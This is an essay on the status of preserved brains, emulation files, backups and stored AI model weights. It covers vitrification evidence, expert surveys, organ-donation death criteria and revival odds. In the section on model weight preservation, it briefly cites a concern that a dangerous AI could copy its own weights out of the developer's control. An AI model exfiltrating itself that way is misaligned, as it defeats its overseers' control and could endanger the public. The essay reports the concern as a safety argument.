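L. Stephen Coles, who studied the biology of ageing, asked for his brain to be part of a study of vitrification. The Alcor Podcast describes the resulting 2026 preprint by Greg Fahy and colleagues as a collaboration with Alcor, which stores people by cryopreservation and so has an interest in the result.

Coles's brain was in poor condition before anyone treated it. He was 73 and dying of cancer, and his brain was short of oxygen for two days before he was declared dead. It then spent three hours in the cold without circulation. The team filled the brain with M22, took small samples from the cortex, plunged them into liquid nitrogen, and kept them for four years.

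The samples formed no ice when the team cooled or warmed them. Under the electron microscope the tissue was dried out and dense, but the cells and synapses were mostly intact, according to the preprint's abstract as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The team also rehydrated some samples in weaker M22, at 75% or 66% of full strength, and the cells recovered their general shape. However, the team examined these samples only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections between neurons are traceable. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* concludes that the compressed tissue might hide torn membranes or washed-out structure.

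The same preprint has more detailed results from rabbits, whose brains were in good condition at the start. Fahy's team diluted the M22 in some of these brains to different concentrations before fixing the tissue. The best images came from a moderate dilution, at which neurons looked more normal and synapses were clear, though according to the commentary, one branch still couldn't be told from two in some places. Further dilution produced neurons that Fahy's team called "exploded", probably because the antifreeze came out too fast. The team reports that it has since solved this problem, but it hasn't published the data.

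Vitrification without fixation has not passed the test that the fixed brains passed. It may have failed to keep the wiring, or it may have kept the wiring in a form that nobody can yet read. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Setting standards for brain preservation quality* describes both possibilities as equally plausible. Only the first would mean that cryonics patients were dead by Merkle's criterion.

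### Whether the wiring is enough

Even if every connection in Alex's brain can be traced, critics can object that a wiring diagram leaves out things that memory may need. A synapse's strength depends partly on the number and type of its receptors. How readily a neuron fires depends on its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. Cells also modify their proteins by attaching small chemical tags. If learning changes any of these without changing the wiring, two brains with the same wiring could have different memories.

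Advocates reply that the fixative keeps the molecules as well. *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* says that glutaraldehyde locks ion channels and receptors in place almost instantly, and Song says that nearly all proteins, fats and nucleic acids remain. A future scanner could then read the molecular detail along with the wiring. It might not need the molecular detail, because some visible features, such as the size of the spine on which a synapse sits, are related to the synapse's strength. The brain may also store the same memory by several mechanisms, so losing one would not harm the memory.

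This is a reasonable answer to the charge that fixation destroys molecular detail, but it is less well supported than the claim about wiring. The microscope images that won the prize can't distinguish individual proteins, so passing the foundation's test isn't direct evidence that proteins are preserved. A receptor could also stay in place while its chemical tags change, since enzymes may keep adding and removing tags in the minutes between cardiac arrest and fixation. In its standards, the foundation treats traceability as a minimum and accepts that receptor types, chemical tags and the excitability of individual neurons may matter too. In an older video, *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8*, the Brain Preservation Foundation says that anyone offering preservation to the public should first make a case that it preserves memories.

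Some surgical patients keep their memories through a flat brain recording, but their receptors, channels and chemical tags all stay in living tissue throughout the operation. These cases therefore don't show which of those components could be lost without losing the memories.

Fruit flies provide better evidence. Researchers reconstructed a fly's whole brain from preserved slices, and a computer model of it partly reproduced how flies feed. The model treats each neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and it leaves out most of the molecular detail. In 2026 Eon Systems connected a version of the model to a simulated body. Song, who co-founded Eon and advises it, calls this a "partial upload" and compares the brain's control of the body to someone steering a character in a video game.

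Strikingly, even this crude model does some fly-like things, which suggests that wiring alone determines a good deal of behaviour. But feeding is an instinct that flies share, and Alex's case depends on memories that nobody else has. The model has not reproduced anything that one particular fly had learned.

### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

With no direct test available, researchers have asked experts to guess. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues put several questions about preserved brains to their 312 neuroscientists in 2024. The same three authors later surveyed 334 American doctors for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). The median answers were as follows:

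| Group | What they estimated the chance of | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | Enough information surviving to decode some long-term memories | 41% |
| Neuroscientists | An accurate emulation from the brain's structure, plus recordings from other members of the species | 40% |
| Neuroscientists | An accurate emulation from the brain's structure, plus recordings from the same animal while it was alive | 62% |
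| Doctors | Enough information surviving that revival might one day be possible | 25.5% |

The first question was whether a brain successfully preserved by the aldehyde method "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". Respondents had to assume that the procedure had worked and that storage could last indefinitely. Their answers are therefore about the nature of memory, and the chance for a real patient would be lower.

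The median of 41% is also a misleading summary, because few respondents were near it. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so many neuroscientists think the information almost certainly isn't there, and many others think it probably is. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, but there were only 33 specialists and the difference could be due to chance.

Adding recordings from the living animal to the emulation question raised the median answer from 40% to 62%, so respondents seem to think that a preserved brain may lack something that could be measured while the animal was alive. Someone planning to be preserved might take this as a reason to have their brain activity recorded first.

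The doctors considered a more specific case in which an elderly patient with no cognitive problems has a cardiac arrest, a team preserves the patient within minutes, and scans and biopsies show intact structure down to the synapses, including the positions of key molecules. They estimated how likely it was that the brain still held much of what the patient's lasting memories and character depend on, enough that some technology, however far off, might be able to revive the patient. The answer of 25.5% leaves out the chance that preservation goes badly, that nobody develops the technology, or that whoever stores the patient never uses it, so it is not a forecast that a quarter of patients will be revived. When asked more generally whether preservation might allow some form of revival, 27.9% of the doctors found it plausible and 47% implausible.

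Neither sample is ideal. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the other neuroscientists replied, but their invitation didn't mention preservation, so enthusiasts were less likely to select themselves. The doctors, whose invitation did mention it, came from an online panel that pays for surveys, and most have no special knowledge of how memory works. The authors are not neutral, since Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation and the other two have argued for preservation elsewhere.

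The doctors' paper compares its 25.5% with the 22% of patients who survive to reach a hospital ward after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. This comparison is weak, as the authors partly acknowledge, because the 22% comes from counting patients who lived, and nobody has yet revived a preserved person.

### What a decoded memory would show

An experiment could do much more than another survey to settle the matter. Suppose researchers teach each of ten rats one of eight routes through a maze, wait until the memory is well established, and preserve the brains. A second team, not told which rat learned which route, then tries to identify each rat's route from its brain alone. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is one in 8^10, or about one in a billion.

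The rats would have to learn different routes of equal difficulty. If the second team only had to separate trained rats from untrained ones, it might succeed by detecting a general effect of learning, without reading the memory itself. The team could study other trained rats to learn how the brain encodes routes, as long as it had no outside information about the ten being tested.

Reading a memory from a preserved brain would show that the brain's structure contained the memory and that preservation had kept it. It would also refute the neuroscientists who think this is impossible even in principle. In the 2024 survey, 45.6% agreed that someone could theoretically read at least one specific memory from a perfect snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose measurements of changing brain activity and 43% chose information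 about the animal's experiences and mental states.

That last answer suggests a problem with doing the same for a person. If investigators used Alex's diaries and photographs to interpret her brain, the information they recovered might come from those records rather than from her brain. In a fair test, they would have to recover something that was absent from everything they had seen but that they could check afterwards, such as where she had hidden a spare key.

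Even a perfect score with the rats would recover only three bits from each animal, because each route is one of eight possibilities. Memories for places might be easier to read than memories of a conversation, and reading either kind would not show that a preserved brain keeps someone's temperament or sense of humour. But critics could no longer say that static structure cannot hold a memory, and the remaining dispute would be about how much of a person it holds.

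Failure would be harder to interpret. The memory might be gone, or it might be there in a code that the second team didn't understand. To tell these apart, researchers would need a method that had already worked on brains preserved under ideal conditions. They could then apply it to brains preserved after longer delays and find out when the memories disappear. Hayworth (2019), in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, asks his colleagues to debate whether the science of the next century will be able to map whole preserved human brains and understand how they compute. Nectome and others have measured time limits for keeping the wiring visible. Until someone reads at least one memory, the limit for keeping a person's memories could be longer or shorter.

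## Whether a digital record has the same status as a preserved body

Suppose a laboratory takes Alex's fixed brain from its jar, slices it, images every slice and burns the tissue, leaving only a file on a disk. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that running an emulation can continue a person's life, much as waking from a coma does. Even if they are right, it isn't obvious what status the file has while nobody is running it.

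### Where the capacity to resume lies

A dried tardigrade needs only water for its own cells to revive it. A fixed brain has most of the right parts in the right places, but they can't function until someone repairs them. The file needs no repair, but a disk can't think any more than a printed list of Alex's synapses could, so a computer would have to do all the processing.

How far the laboratory has got also matters. A raw scan is a very large set of pictures. Someone still has to trace the neurons in them, infer how strong each connection was, and turn the results into a program before there is an emulation that a computer could run.

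| | What it needs in order to resume | What does the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Dried tardigrade** | Water | Its own cells |
| **Fixed brain** | Repair of most of its proteins | Its own cells |
| **Raw scan** | Conversion into a program, then a computer | The computer |
| **Finished emulation on a disk** | A computer | The computer |

This raises a difficulty for the view that stored people are neither alive nor dead. Gilmore's version depends on a capacity inside the organism, which only the tardigrade has. His account is also about biological life, so it wouldn't count even a running emulation as alive. Applying the account to Alex's file requires replacing metabolism with mental activity.

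The disk itself is neither alive nor dead, but only because, like Gilmore's toaster, it has never lived. We can't infer anything about Alex from the disk's status.

A defender of the view could reply that the tardigrade depends on outside help too, and that the file needs a computer as the tardigrade needs water. This reply has some force, since the same computer could run Alex or her neighbour, depending only on the file. But water doesn't carry out the tardigrade's metabolism, whereas the computer would carry out every step of Alex's thinking. If a file can have the capacity to think even though a computer has to do all the thinking, it is hard to see why a fixed brain wouldn't have it too, given a good enough repair machine.

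The view works better for a computer that has the finished emulation installed but is switched off. Like Gilmore's parked car, it is in working order and only has to be started. But if a technician takes out the disk and puts it on a shelf, neither the disk nor the computer can run Alex on its own. On the adapted account, she would die whenever someone removed the disk and stop being dead whenever someone put it back, even though the file stayed the same.

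The information view avoids this problem because it doesn't matter on that view whether a brain or a file preserves the information. If the scan captured every relevant feature, the file determines what Alex remembered as fully as her brain did, and H(X|Y) is the same for both. However, a theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that nothing a laboratory computes from her remains, including the scan, can contain more information about her than the remains did. If the microscope was too coarse to capture every relevant feature and the laboratory burned the slices, the missing information was lost, and on this view she may have died in the laboratory.

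One could also rank records by how close they are to resuming. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this kind of potential when they ask how much moral consideration an AI deserves for what it could become. They argue that a large boulder wouldn't have the relevant potential even if technology could turn it into a superintelligence. An AI that would become superintelligent if someone removed a safety limit has more potential than one that needs vastly more computing power. By this standard, the finished emulation ranks above the raw scan, and the raw scan probably ranks above the fixed brain, which someone would have to scan or repair first. Many people would put the brain first, because it is the organ she thought with. Potential in this sense also depends partly on what is likely to happen, so it isn't a fact about the record alone.

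### Paused emulations and scans that have never run

A person stored as a file probably has no experiences. Most accounts on which an emulation could be conscious tie its experience to a process, and a file is not a process, just as a chess program on a disk isn't considering any moves. Bostrom and Shulman think that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, and that running it at double speed produces the same amount in half the time. By the same reasoning, a program that nobody runs produces none, however long it is stored. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) describes a related proposal that consciousness may need a stream of computation that continues on its own between tasks.

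In integrated information theory, which Bostrom and Shulman reject, experience depends on a system's physical organization rather than its activity, and some supporters think even silent neurons could contribute to experience. But a disk is organized nothing like a brain, so the theory gives no reason to expect a disk to have Alex's experiences.

If the process accounts are right, Alex can't be bored, lonely or in pain while she is a file. Her keeper could still wrong her, but not by making her storage unpleasant.

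A paused emulation has no experiences either, but it contains more than a scan does. A computer runs an emulation in small steps, calculating the state of every simulated neuron from its state a moment earlier. To pause it, an operator saves the latest state and doesn't calculate the next one. When the operator restarts it a year later, the computer calculates the same step it would have calculated without the pause, and Alex finishes her sentence without noticing a gap. A scan of her fixed brain doesn't include a complete state, because fixation removed the electrical part, so engineers would have to supply a plausible starting state.

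The paused emulation may also have lived for a while. If Alex spent a year as an emulation before the pause, deleting the saved state would destroy her memories of that year, even if the original scan survived. The emulation has also been shown to work, whereas nobody knows whether a scan that has never been run would produce a functioning person.

The difference between a paused emulation and a scan that has never been run may be too small to make one a sleeping person and the other only a document. Suppose a technician runs the scan for one second and saves it again. The new file is hardly different from the old one, and it would be strange if that second had turned a document into a person. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. An idle file has no conscious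 experience, so this doesn't strictly apply, but it would be natural to extend the principle to files that are identical digit for digit.

A file's history must matter somewhat, though. Imagine software generates a detailed brain file for a woman who never existed. Deleting it before anyone runs it would prevent a life, but hardly anyone would say it ended one. If someone did run it, Yoshizawa and Kanai's account implies that the woman's invented memories would be part of her self, although the events never happened. So a file's history may matter less once the file is running, but before then, Alex's scan is a record of somebody because of its history.

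### A backup of someone still alive

Suppose instead that Alex never had a cardiac arrest, and that every year a harmless scanner copies her brain to a file in a vault. Few people would say that the vault contains a second person, or that Alex is suspended there while she goes on living. Yet the file could be identical to the one her keeper had in the original story, so an intact record is not enough to make something a person.

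If the vault contained a frozen duplicate of Alex instead of a file, and the duplicate would wake up when thawed, many people would say that there were two human beings and that smashing the frozen one would be killing someone. Gilmore's account can explain the difference, because the duplicate has a capacity that the file lacks. The amount of information can't explain it, since the duplicate and the file could contain the same amount. But the information view is about when someone is dead, not about which objects are people. It implies only that Alex isn't dead as long as enough information about her survives, and the backup makes no difference to that while she is alive and well.

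In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that death may be a matter of degree. He imagines a conscious AI called Shriya who is destroyed in a parachuting accident and restored from a backup made five months earlier. To the restored Shriya, it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has lost five months and will have to retake her knitting course. If the last backup had been ten years old, she would have lost much more. If it dated from when she was five, Schwitzgebel thinks the accident would be "much more like death".

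Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who has written about the ethics of emulation, takes a similar view. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that death always involves "the irreversible stopping of experience and identity", but that emulations could have "partial deaths" in which they lose only the memories since their last backup.

A backup can become out of date in other ways. Suppose Shriya committed a crime in July, before the accident. Schwitzgebel points out that if someone had installed the March backup in a second body straight away, that second Shriya wouldn't be responsible for the first one's crime. The restored Shriya can argue that the only difference in her case is that the backup was installed later. If she is right, the file preserves Shriya as she was in March, and the ways she changed afterwards are lost.

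Deleting a backup while its owner is alive seems to wrong the owner. Schwitzgebel thinks that a villain who secretly deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs it, but he isn't sure whether this is more like assault or reckless endangerment. In either case, the victim is the living Shriya. Removing someone's reserve parachute would be wrong for much the same reason, even though a parachute isn't a person, so the wrong done to Shriya doesn't show that her backup is a person.

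### Two identical files

If the keeper of the Alex who survives only as a file copies it to a second disk in another city, there is still only one stored person on the information view. The second disk makes it less likely that a fire would destroy the record, but it adds nothing to what anyone could learn about her, so H(X|Y) is the same however many copies exist.

Counting disks would give odd results anyway. Storage systems can spread a file over three disks so that any two are enough to rebuild it. Any of the three pairs could then restore Alex, but it would be strange to conclude that the system contained three people.

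The difficulty comes when someone runs both copies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or another instance of the same one. Yoshizawa and Kanai hold that two running systems with the same memories, beliefs and goals have the same self, but that each is a separate candidate for having its own welfare. This distinction is sensible, and it means that running both copies would at least double the number of beings that someone could harm.

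If two copies of Alex's scan are run, the stored information doesn't settle which of them is Alex. If running a scan continues her life, both seem to be her. But then they must also be the same person as each other, which seems wrong, because within a minute one could be asleep while the other was making dinner. It seems better to say that one person was in storage and that her life can continue in two directions, even though the two resulting people are not identical to each other. If two people had been in storage all along, the number of people on a disk would depend on how many copies a technician runs centuries later.

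Extra copies make a digital record much harder to lose but easier to steal, and whoever holds a copy may be able to run it. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating the software of a digital mind could amount to kidnapping. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preservation, raises the related worry that someone with bad intentions could control the system on which an emulation runs. This worry is greater for people who believe that the emulation would really be them.

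### Deleting one file and deleting the last

On the information view, deleting one of two identical, never-run files does not kill Alex. Deleting the last one does, unless her brain or some other sufficient record still exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that deleting an emulation is "at worst like property damage" if other copies exist, because someone can restore it from them. He likes that this reasoning doesn't require knowing whether emulations are conscious.

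Deleting a copy can therefore be harmless or fatal, depending on whether another copy exists. Suppose two keepers each have a copy of Alex's record, and each decides to save money by deleting it, relying on the other's. The first deletion leaves Alex as she was and the second kills her, although both keepers did the same thing for the same reason. If they delete their copies at the same moment, she dies, although neither deletion alone would have killed her.

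This conflicts with the principle that whether something dies depends only on what happens inside it, which Gilmore and Hershenov both accept. Defenders of the information view can give up the principle for files without much difficulty. Burning a copy of a novel destroys the novel only if no other copies remain, and nobody expects the fire itself to be different in that case. But the comparison works only if Alex, like a novel, can exist in several places at once, which people who think of her as a particular brain will deny.

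Supporters of emulation disagree about copies that have run separately, and *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* contrasts two of their views. Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley hold that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending one is a death. Kenneth Hayworth has argued that identity consists mainly in memories, which could make it permissible to delete a branch as long as the memories persist. The two views agree about a pair of files that nobody has run, but not about an emulation that has been awake for an afternoon, has an intact backup from that morning, and would rather not be deleted. Hayworth's view seems too permissive if it allows someone to override that preference just because the emulation would lose only a few hours of memories.

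In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. The analogy works well for pain, since an emulated mouse might suffer when someone pinches its simulated tail. It is much less helpful for deletion, because a deleted emulation could be restored from a backup, and real animals have no equivalent.

### If running the file would not continue her life

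The physicist Adrian Kent notes in *Replication Ethics* (2017) that even if an emulation of someone's brain were conscious, it wouldn't necessarily be the same person. If the starting assumption is false, Alex's file is only a very detailed description of her. Copying it would be like copying a biography, and running it would create a new woman with Alex's memories. Her keeper might have reasons for or against running it, but could not justify doing so as a rescue of Alex.

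In that case, someone might one day repair the preserved brain, and the repaired brain might still be Alex. Slicing the brain to make the file would destroy her last chance, however accurate the scan. A keeper who is unsure about the assumption therefore has a good reason not to slice the brain until it is necessary, since a laboratory can turn a brain into a file later but can't recover the original tissue from a file.

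### The weights of retired AI models

Anthropic keeps the weights of its AI models partly in case retiring a model harms it. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists, to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Its other reasons included research and users' attachment to particular models, and it described possible harm to the models themselves as the most speculative.

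The commitment doesn't imply that a retired model is a stored person, and Anthropic says it is uncertain about its models' moral status. A retired model can also remain in use. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model.

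A set of weights resembles a finished emulation more than a raw scan, because it needs only suitable software and hardware to run. But weights may not be the right thing to keep. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to an entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model. If so, keeping the weights but deleting the conversations would be like preserving what all of Alex's copies had in common and discarding what each had experienced. *The Artificial Self* notes that an AI could also identify with a persona or a whole family of models, in which case replacing its weights would be more like growing older than dying.

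Bostrom and Shulman recommended keeping more than the weights. They would prefer developers of the most advanced AIs to store the full state of each running instance when it ends. Where that costs too much, they suggest keeping enough to reconstruct the end state exactly, such as the trained model, the random numbers it used and everything the user typed. This fits the information view, under which an instance has lost nothing if someone could rebuild it exactly, even if no disk contains its final state. Bostrom and Shulman think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running the AI on such storage. One purpose of the storage is to let developers restrict an AI now for safety and compensate it later.

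Olle Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* (2025) that Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights could be dangerous. Anthropic might discover, after releasing a model, that the model is extremely good at designing biological weapons or improving itself. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy them out, so Häggström thinks Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise. Storing the weights offline would reduce the risk but not remove it. Even if the file were a stored person, the danger could be a reason to delete it, but deleting it would then need the same kind of justification as killing someone.

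## Whether a person who is never revived was dead all along

Merkle writes in *Will Cryonics Work?* that a person in storage lives if someone develops and applies a way to revive them before the information in their brain disappears, and dies if the information disappears first.

Suppose that Alex's keeper looks after her brain perfectly, acquires a machine that could revive her, and never switches it on. By this rule she hasn't died, because the information is intact, but she also hasn't lived, because nobody has revived her. Merkle could reply that the rule will apply to her eventually, since no record lasts for ever. His list of ways to lose a patient runs from the failure of a cryonics organisation to the end of the universe. But that may take a long time, since he calculates that someone in liquid nitrogen would take about 6,000 years to absorb a dose of background radiation that would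 be lethal today. The rule covers the ways storage can end, but it doesn't settle Alex's status while she is stored.

A stored person's status might depend on whether anyone could revive her. It might instead depend on whether anyone ever will, in which case a person who is never revived was dead all along. Or it might depend only on the condition of the record, regardless of what anyone can or will do with it.

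### Two identical records

Suppose the keeper also has the brain of another man, Ben, preserved exactly as well as Alex's. In 2300 the keeper tosses a coin, revives Alex, and never revives Ben. What was Ben's status in 2200?

If being dead depended on what happened later, Ben was already dead in 2200 and Alex wasn't, although no examination could have found a relevant difference between them. This is less paradoxical than it sounds. A goal in the tenth minute of a football match can be the winning goal because of what happens in the other eighty, even though the later play doesn't alter the shot. Similarly, the coin toss would make it true that Ben was dead in 2200 without changing his brain at that time.

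The problem with this view is that nobody could ever kill a stored person. If an arsonist burned both brains in 2250, nobody would ever revive Alex or Ben. Both would therefore count as dead from the time their hearts stopped, and the arsonist would have killed no one. The same reasoning applies to patients in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. If a murderer cut off the hospital's power before the surgeons could rewarm a patient, the patient's circulation would never resume. The patient would then count as having died when the surgeons stopped it, before the murderer acted.

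One could try to repair the view by asking whether someone would have revived Alex if the arsonist hadn't interfered. But then her status would depend on her keeper's plans, so she would die when the keeper decided not to revive her and stop being dead if the keeper reconsidered.

The view that Ben's status depends on what someone could do avoids some of these results, since the keeper could have revived either of them in 2300. But "could" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using a bypass machine to restore circulation in a patient whose heart has stopped. Doctors can't do this if the hospital has no machine. If the patient has refused resuscitation, they can't do it ethically, even if a machine is available.

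As with Oderberg's drowning victim, whether Ben is dead should not depend on what equipment is available. If it did, he might die when a courier took his jar to a country without a revival machine, and stop being dead on the way back. If "could" refers to anything that physics allows, the journey makes no difference, but then his status depends only on the laws of nature and his brain, and so on the condition of the record.

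If only the condition of the record counts, Alex and Ben had the same status in 2200 and the coin toss didn't change it. Views differ on what that status was. On Merkle's view, neither had died. On the organism view, both had, at least if its definition of death leaves out irreversibility, as Hershenov proposed. On Feldman's view, they may have been neither alive nor dead. None of these views implies that Ben is dead because nobody revived him.

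The possibility of an unwilling keeper is another reason to prefer this answer. If Alex's status depended on whether her keeper was going to revive her, the keeper could justify refusing by saying that the jar contains no patient, which would be true only because the keeper had decided not to wake her. If her status depended on the available equipment, the keeper could end her life by smashing the machine without touching her brain. If it depends on the record, the keeper's decisions affect what happens to her but don't change her status until they change the record.

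This answer separates being dead from never coming back, which most people think of together. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on death described it as somewhat indeterminate whether a temporary end of life would be enough for death. Lives that end have nearly always ended for good, so people have seldom needed to decide what "dead" means in other cases.

### Why doctors declare death before it is irreversible

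Medicine nevertheless relies on a version of the view that death depends on what will happen. In donation after circulatory death, doctors and the family of a patient with no hope of meaningful recovery agree to withdraw life support. After the patient's heart stops, the doctors wait a few minutes, declare death, and let surgeons remove the organs. Someone might still have been able to restart the heart, so the loss of circulation may not yet be irreversible. It is permanent because nobody is going to try.

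Donation after circulatory death is now routine. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, counted 943 such donors in 2010 and 7,283 in 2024, when they made up 43% of all deceased donors (OPTN (2026)). Its policy used to require a waiting period of unspecified length. In the second half of 2026 its board adopted a minimum of five minutes, according to HRSA's *OPTN Board Approves Policy Changes for Donation after Circulatory Death*.

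The wait is meant to make sure that the heart won't restart by itself. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026) also recommends at least five minutes for adults, and cites a large study in which the latest spontaneous restart came after 4 minutes and 20 seconds. A five-minute wait does not rule out resuscitation, which might still have worked on Alex at that point.

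Procaccio and colleagues surveyed about forty experts from 18 countries for the European Society for Organ Transplantation. At least three-quarters agreed that death should be defined as the permanent absence of brain function, meaning that function won't return spontaneously and nobody will restore it. Taken literally, this definition implies that Alex died on the couch if nobody ever revives her, but never died if somebody does. The panel was thinking of organ donors and presumably didn't intend this.

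Critics mentioned by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that a decision not to resuscitate can explain why a doctor declares death at a particular moment, but can't be part of what makes the patient dead. Some add that the people who want the organs have a conflict of interest. *Ethical Issues in Uncontrolled Donation After Circulatory Determination of Death* reports defenders' reply that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because the loss quickly and inevitably becomes irreversible if nobody attempts resuscitation.

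This is a good reply for donors, but it doesn't work for Alex. Without circulation, a donor's brain soon decays beyond anything medicine could restore, so the prediction that nobody will intervene can be proved wrong only for a short time. Preservation is meant to prevent that decay, so Alex's condition could be permanent for thousands of years without becoming irreversible. The cases also differ morally. Doctors leave a donor's heart stopped because the patient or the family has decided against further treatment, whereas a keeper who was unwilling to revive Alex would be acting against Alex's wishes.

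Normothermic regional perfusion, a newer procedure, shows how awkward it is to base death on a prediction. Doctors declare a donor dead and then use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs, which keeps them in better condition. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross says this means "taking organs from people who are no longer dead" (NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026)). Procaccio and colleagues answer that death depends on the brain, so the pump doesn't reverse it as long as no significant blood flow reaches the brain. Surgeons therefore clamp the vessels that lead to the head.

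OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) acknowledges verified but extremely rare cases in which blood reached the brain despite the clamps. OPTN's board approved the first national policy on the procedure on 6 November 2026, and it takes effect a month later. Under the policy, surgeons should also cut the vessels open above the clamps so that any blood that gets through drains away. Surgeons who do this are ensuring that the brain stays inactive, rather than only predicting that it will.

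American law still differs from the practice, because the Uniform Determination of Death Act uses the word "irreversible". In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set up a committee to revise the act. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists the choice between "irreversible" and "permanent" first among the questions the committee had to answer. The commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023), a June draft, offered the two words as alternatives.

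The commission paused the work indefinitely that autumn because it feared that views about death were too diverse for a revision to be widely adopted (Scientific American). The committee's leaders confirmed the pause a few months later in an editorial, *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024). The Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* page still lists a committee on the subject.

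In the University at Buffalo discussion, philosophers debated Alan Shewmon's proposal to use two terms. A person "passes away" when their functions stop permanently, and "deanimation" comes later, when the loss is irreversible. Hershenov saw some sense in this, because families naturally mourn when the breathing and pulse stop and shouldn't have to wait for a point that nobody can observe. Feit thought that passing away was not what "death" means in biology. Both points seem right. Alex's family may need to hold a funeral long before anyone knows whether she will be revived, but that need doesn't make her brain different from Ben's.

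### The odds of eventual revival

Even if Alex's prospects don't determine her status, they matter a great deal to her. Suppose that in each year of storage, someone revives her with probability r and something destroys the record with probability h. Both probabilities are constant, and small enough that we can ignore the chance of both events happening in the same year.

The chance that someone revives her in the first year is r. For revival to come in the second year, neither event can have happened in the first, so the chance is r(1 − r − h). For the third year it is r(1 − r − h)², and so on. The sum over all years is:

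r + r(1 − r − h) + r(1 − r − h)² + … = r/(r + h)

In other words, one of the two events is bound to happen eventually, and the only question is which comes first. If r and h are both 0.5%, she has an even chance. If the keeper will never revive her, r is 0 and so is her chance of revival, however safe the storage. The table shows how the two cases develop:

| | Still stored | Revived | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
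| **r = h = 0.5%, after 100 years** | 36.6% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| **r = h = 0.5%, after 300 years** | 4.9% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| **r = 0, h = 0.5%, after 100 years** | 60.6% | 0% | 39.4% |
| **r = 0, h = 0.5%, after 300 years** | 22.2% | 0% | 77.8% |

If the keeper is unwilling to revive Alex and the record has a 0.5% yearly risk of being destroyed, it lasts 200 years on average. Under Merkle's rule, Alex dies when the record is destroyed. If the yearly risk, h, is also 0, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Merkle's rule doesn't cover this case, in which nobody revives her and nothing ever destroys the record.

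In reality, the yearly chances wouldn't be constant. If nobody can revive anyone for the first century, Alex has to survive that long, and her overall chance of revival falls from 50% to about 30%. Uncertainty about the keeper also lowers her chance. Suppose half of all keepers have a 1% chance of reviving her each year and the other half never will, with h at 0.5% for both. The average r is still 0.5%, but her overall chance is only 33%, because she has a two-thirds chance with a willing keeper and none with an unwilling one.

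Merkle puts the probability that cryonics will work at 85% or more. To match that figure in this model, revival would have to be nearly six times as likely as loss in any given year. But he assumes that the preservation is good and that someone will apply the technology once it exists, and he sets aside dystopian futures. He also warns against multiplying closely related risks together. For instance, if an organisation survives, its civilisation probably has too. It's less clear that an organisation able to look after Alex for centuries would also be willing to revive her.

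### What endless storage takes away

Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) argues that if death is bad for the person who dies, it is bad because of the life it takes away. Being dead isn't unpleasant, and people don't usually object to being unconscious unless they lose waking life by it. Nagel remarks that almost anyone would be indifferent between immediate death and an immediate coma that ends in death twenty years later without their waking up.

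Nagel also considers suspended animation. Someone who was frozen for three hundred years and then woke could experience the interval as no more than a sharp break. Their friends might be dead and the language changed, but they would still have the rest of their life. He therefore thinks it would be inappropriate to pity people whose lives are only temporarily suspended.

These remarks imply that how bad storage is for Alex depends on whether she is revived. Suppose she would have forty good years after revival. She gets them all even if she wakes in three hundred years, but if she never wakes, she gets none, just as if someone had cremated her on the day her heart stopped. Endless storage deprives her of as much as death does, even if she is never dead. A keeper who refuses to revive her can't excuse the refusal by pointing out that her brain is still in perfect condition.

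The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general principle that an event is bad for someone to the extent that it makes their total lifetime welfare lower than it would otherwise have been. By this principle, if Alex would wake only to be tortured, the keeper would benefit her by leaving her in the jar.

Epicurus would deny that Alex loses anything, because he held that only experiences are good or bad for us, and a stored person has none. One reply is that people want things besides experiences. If Alex wanted to see the twenty-fourth century and her keeper prevents it, her desire is frustrated whether or not she ever finds out. Nagel similarly thinks that a man whose friends secretly betray him has suffered a misfortune, even if he never learns of it.

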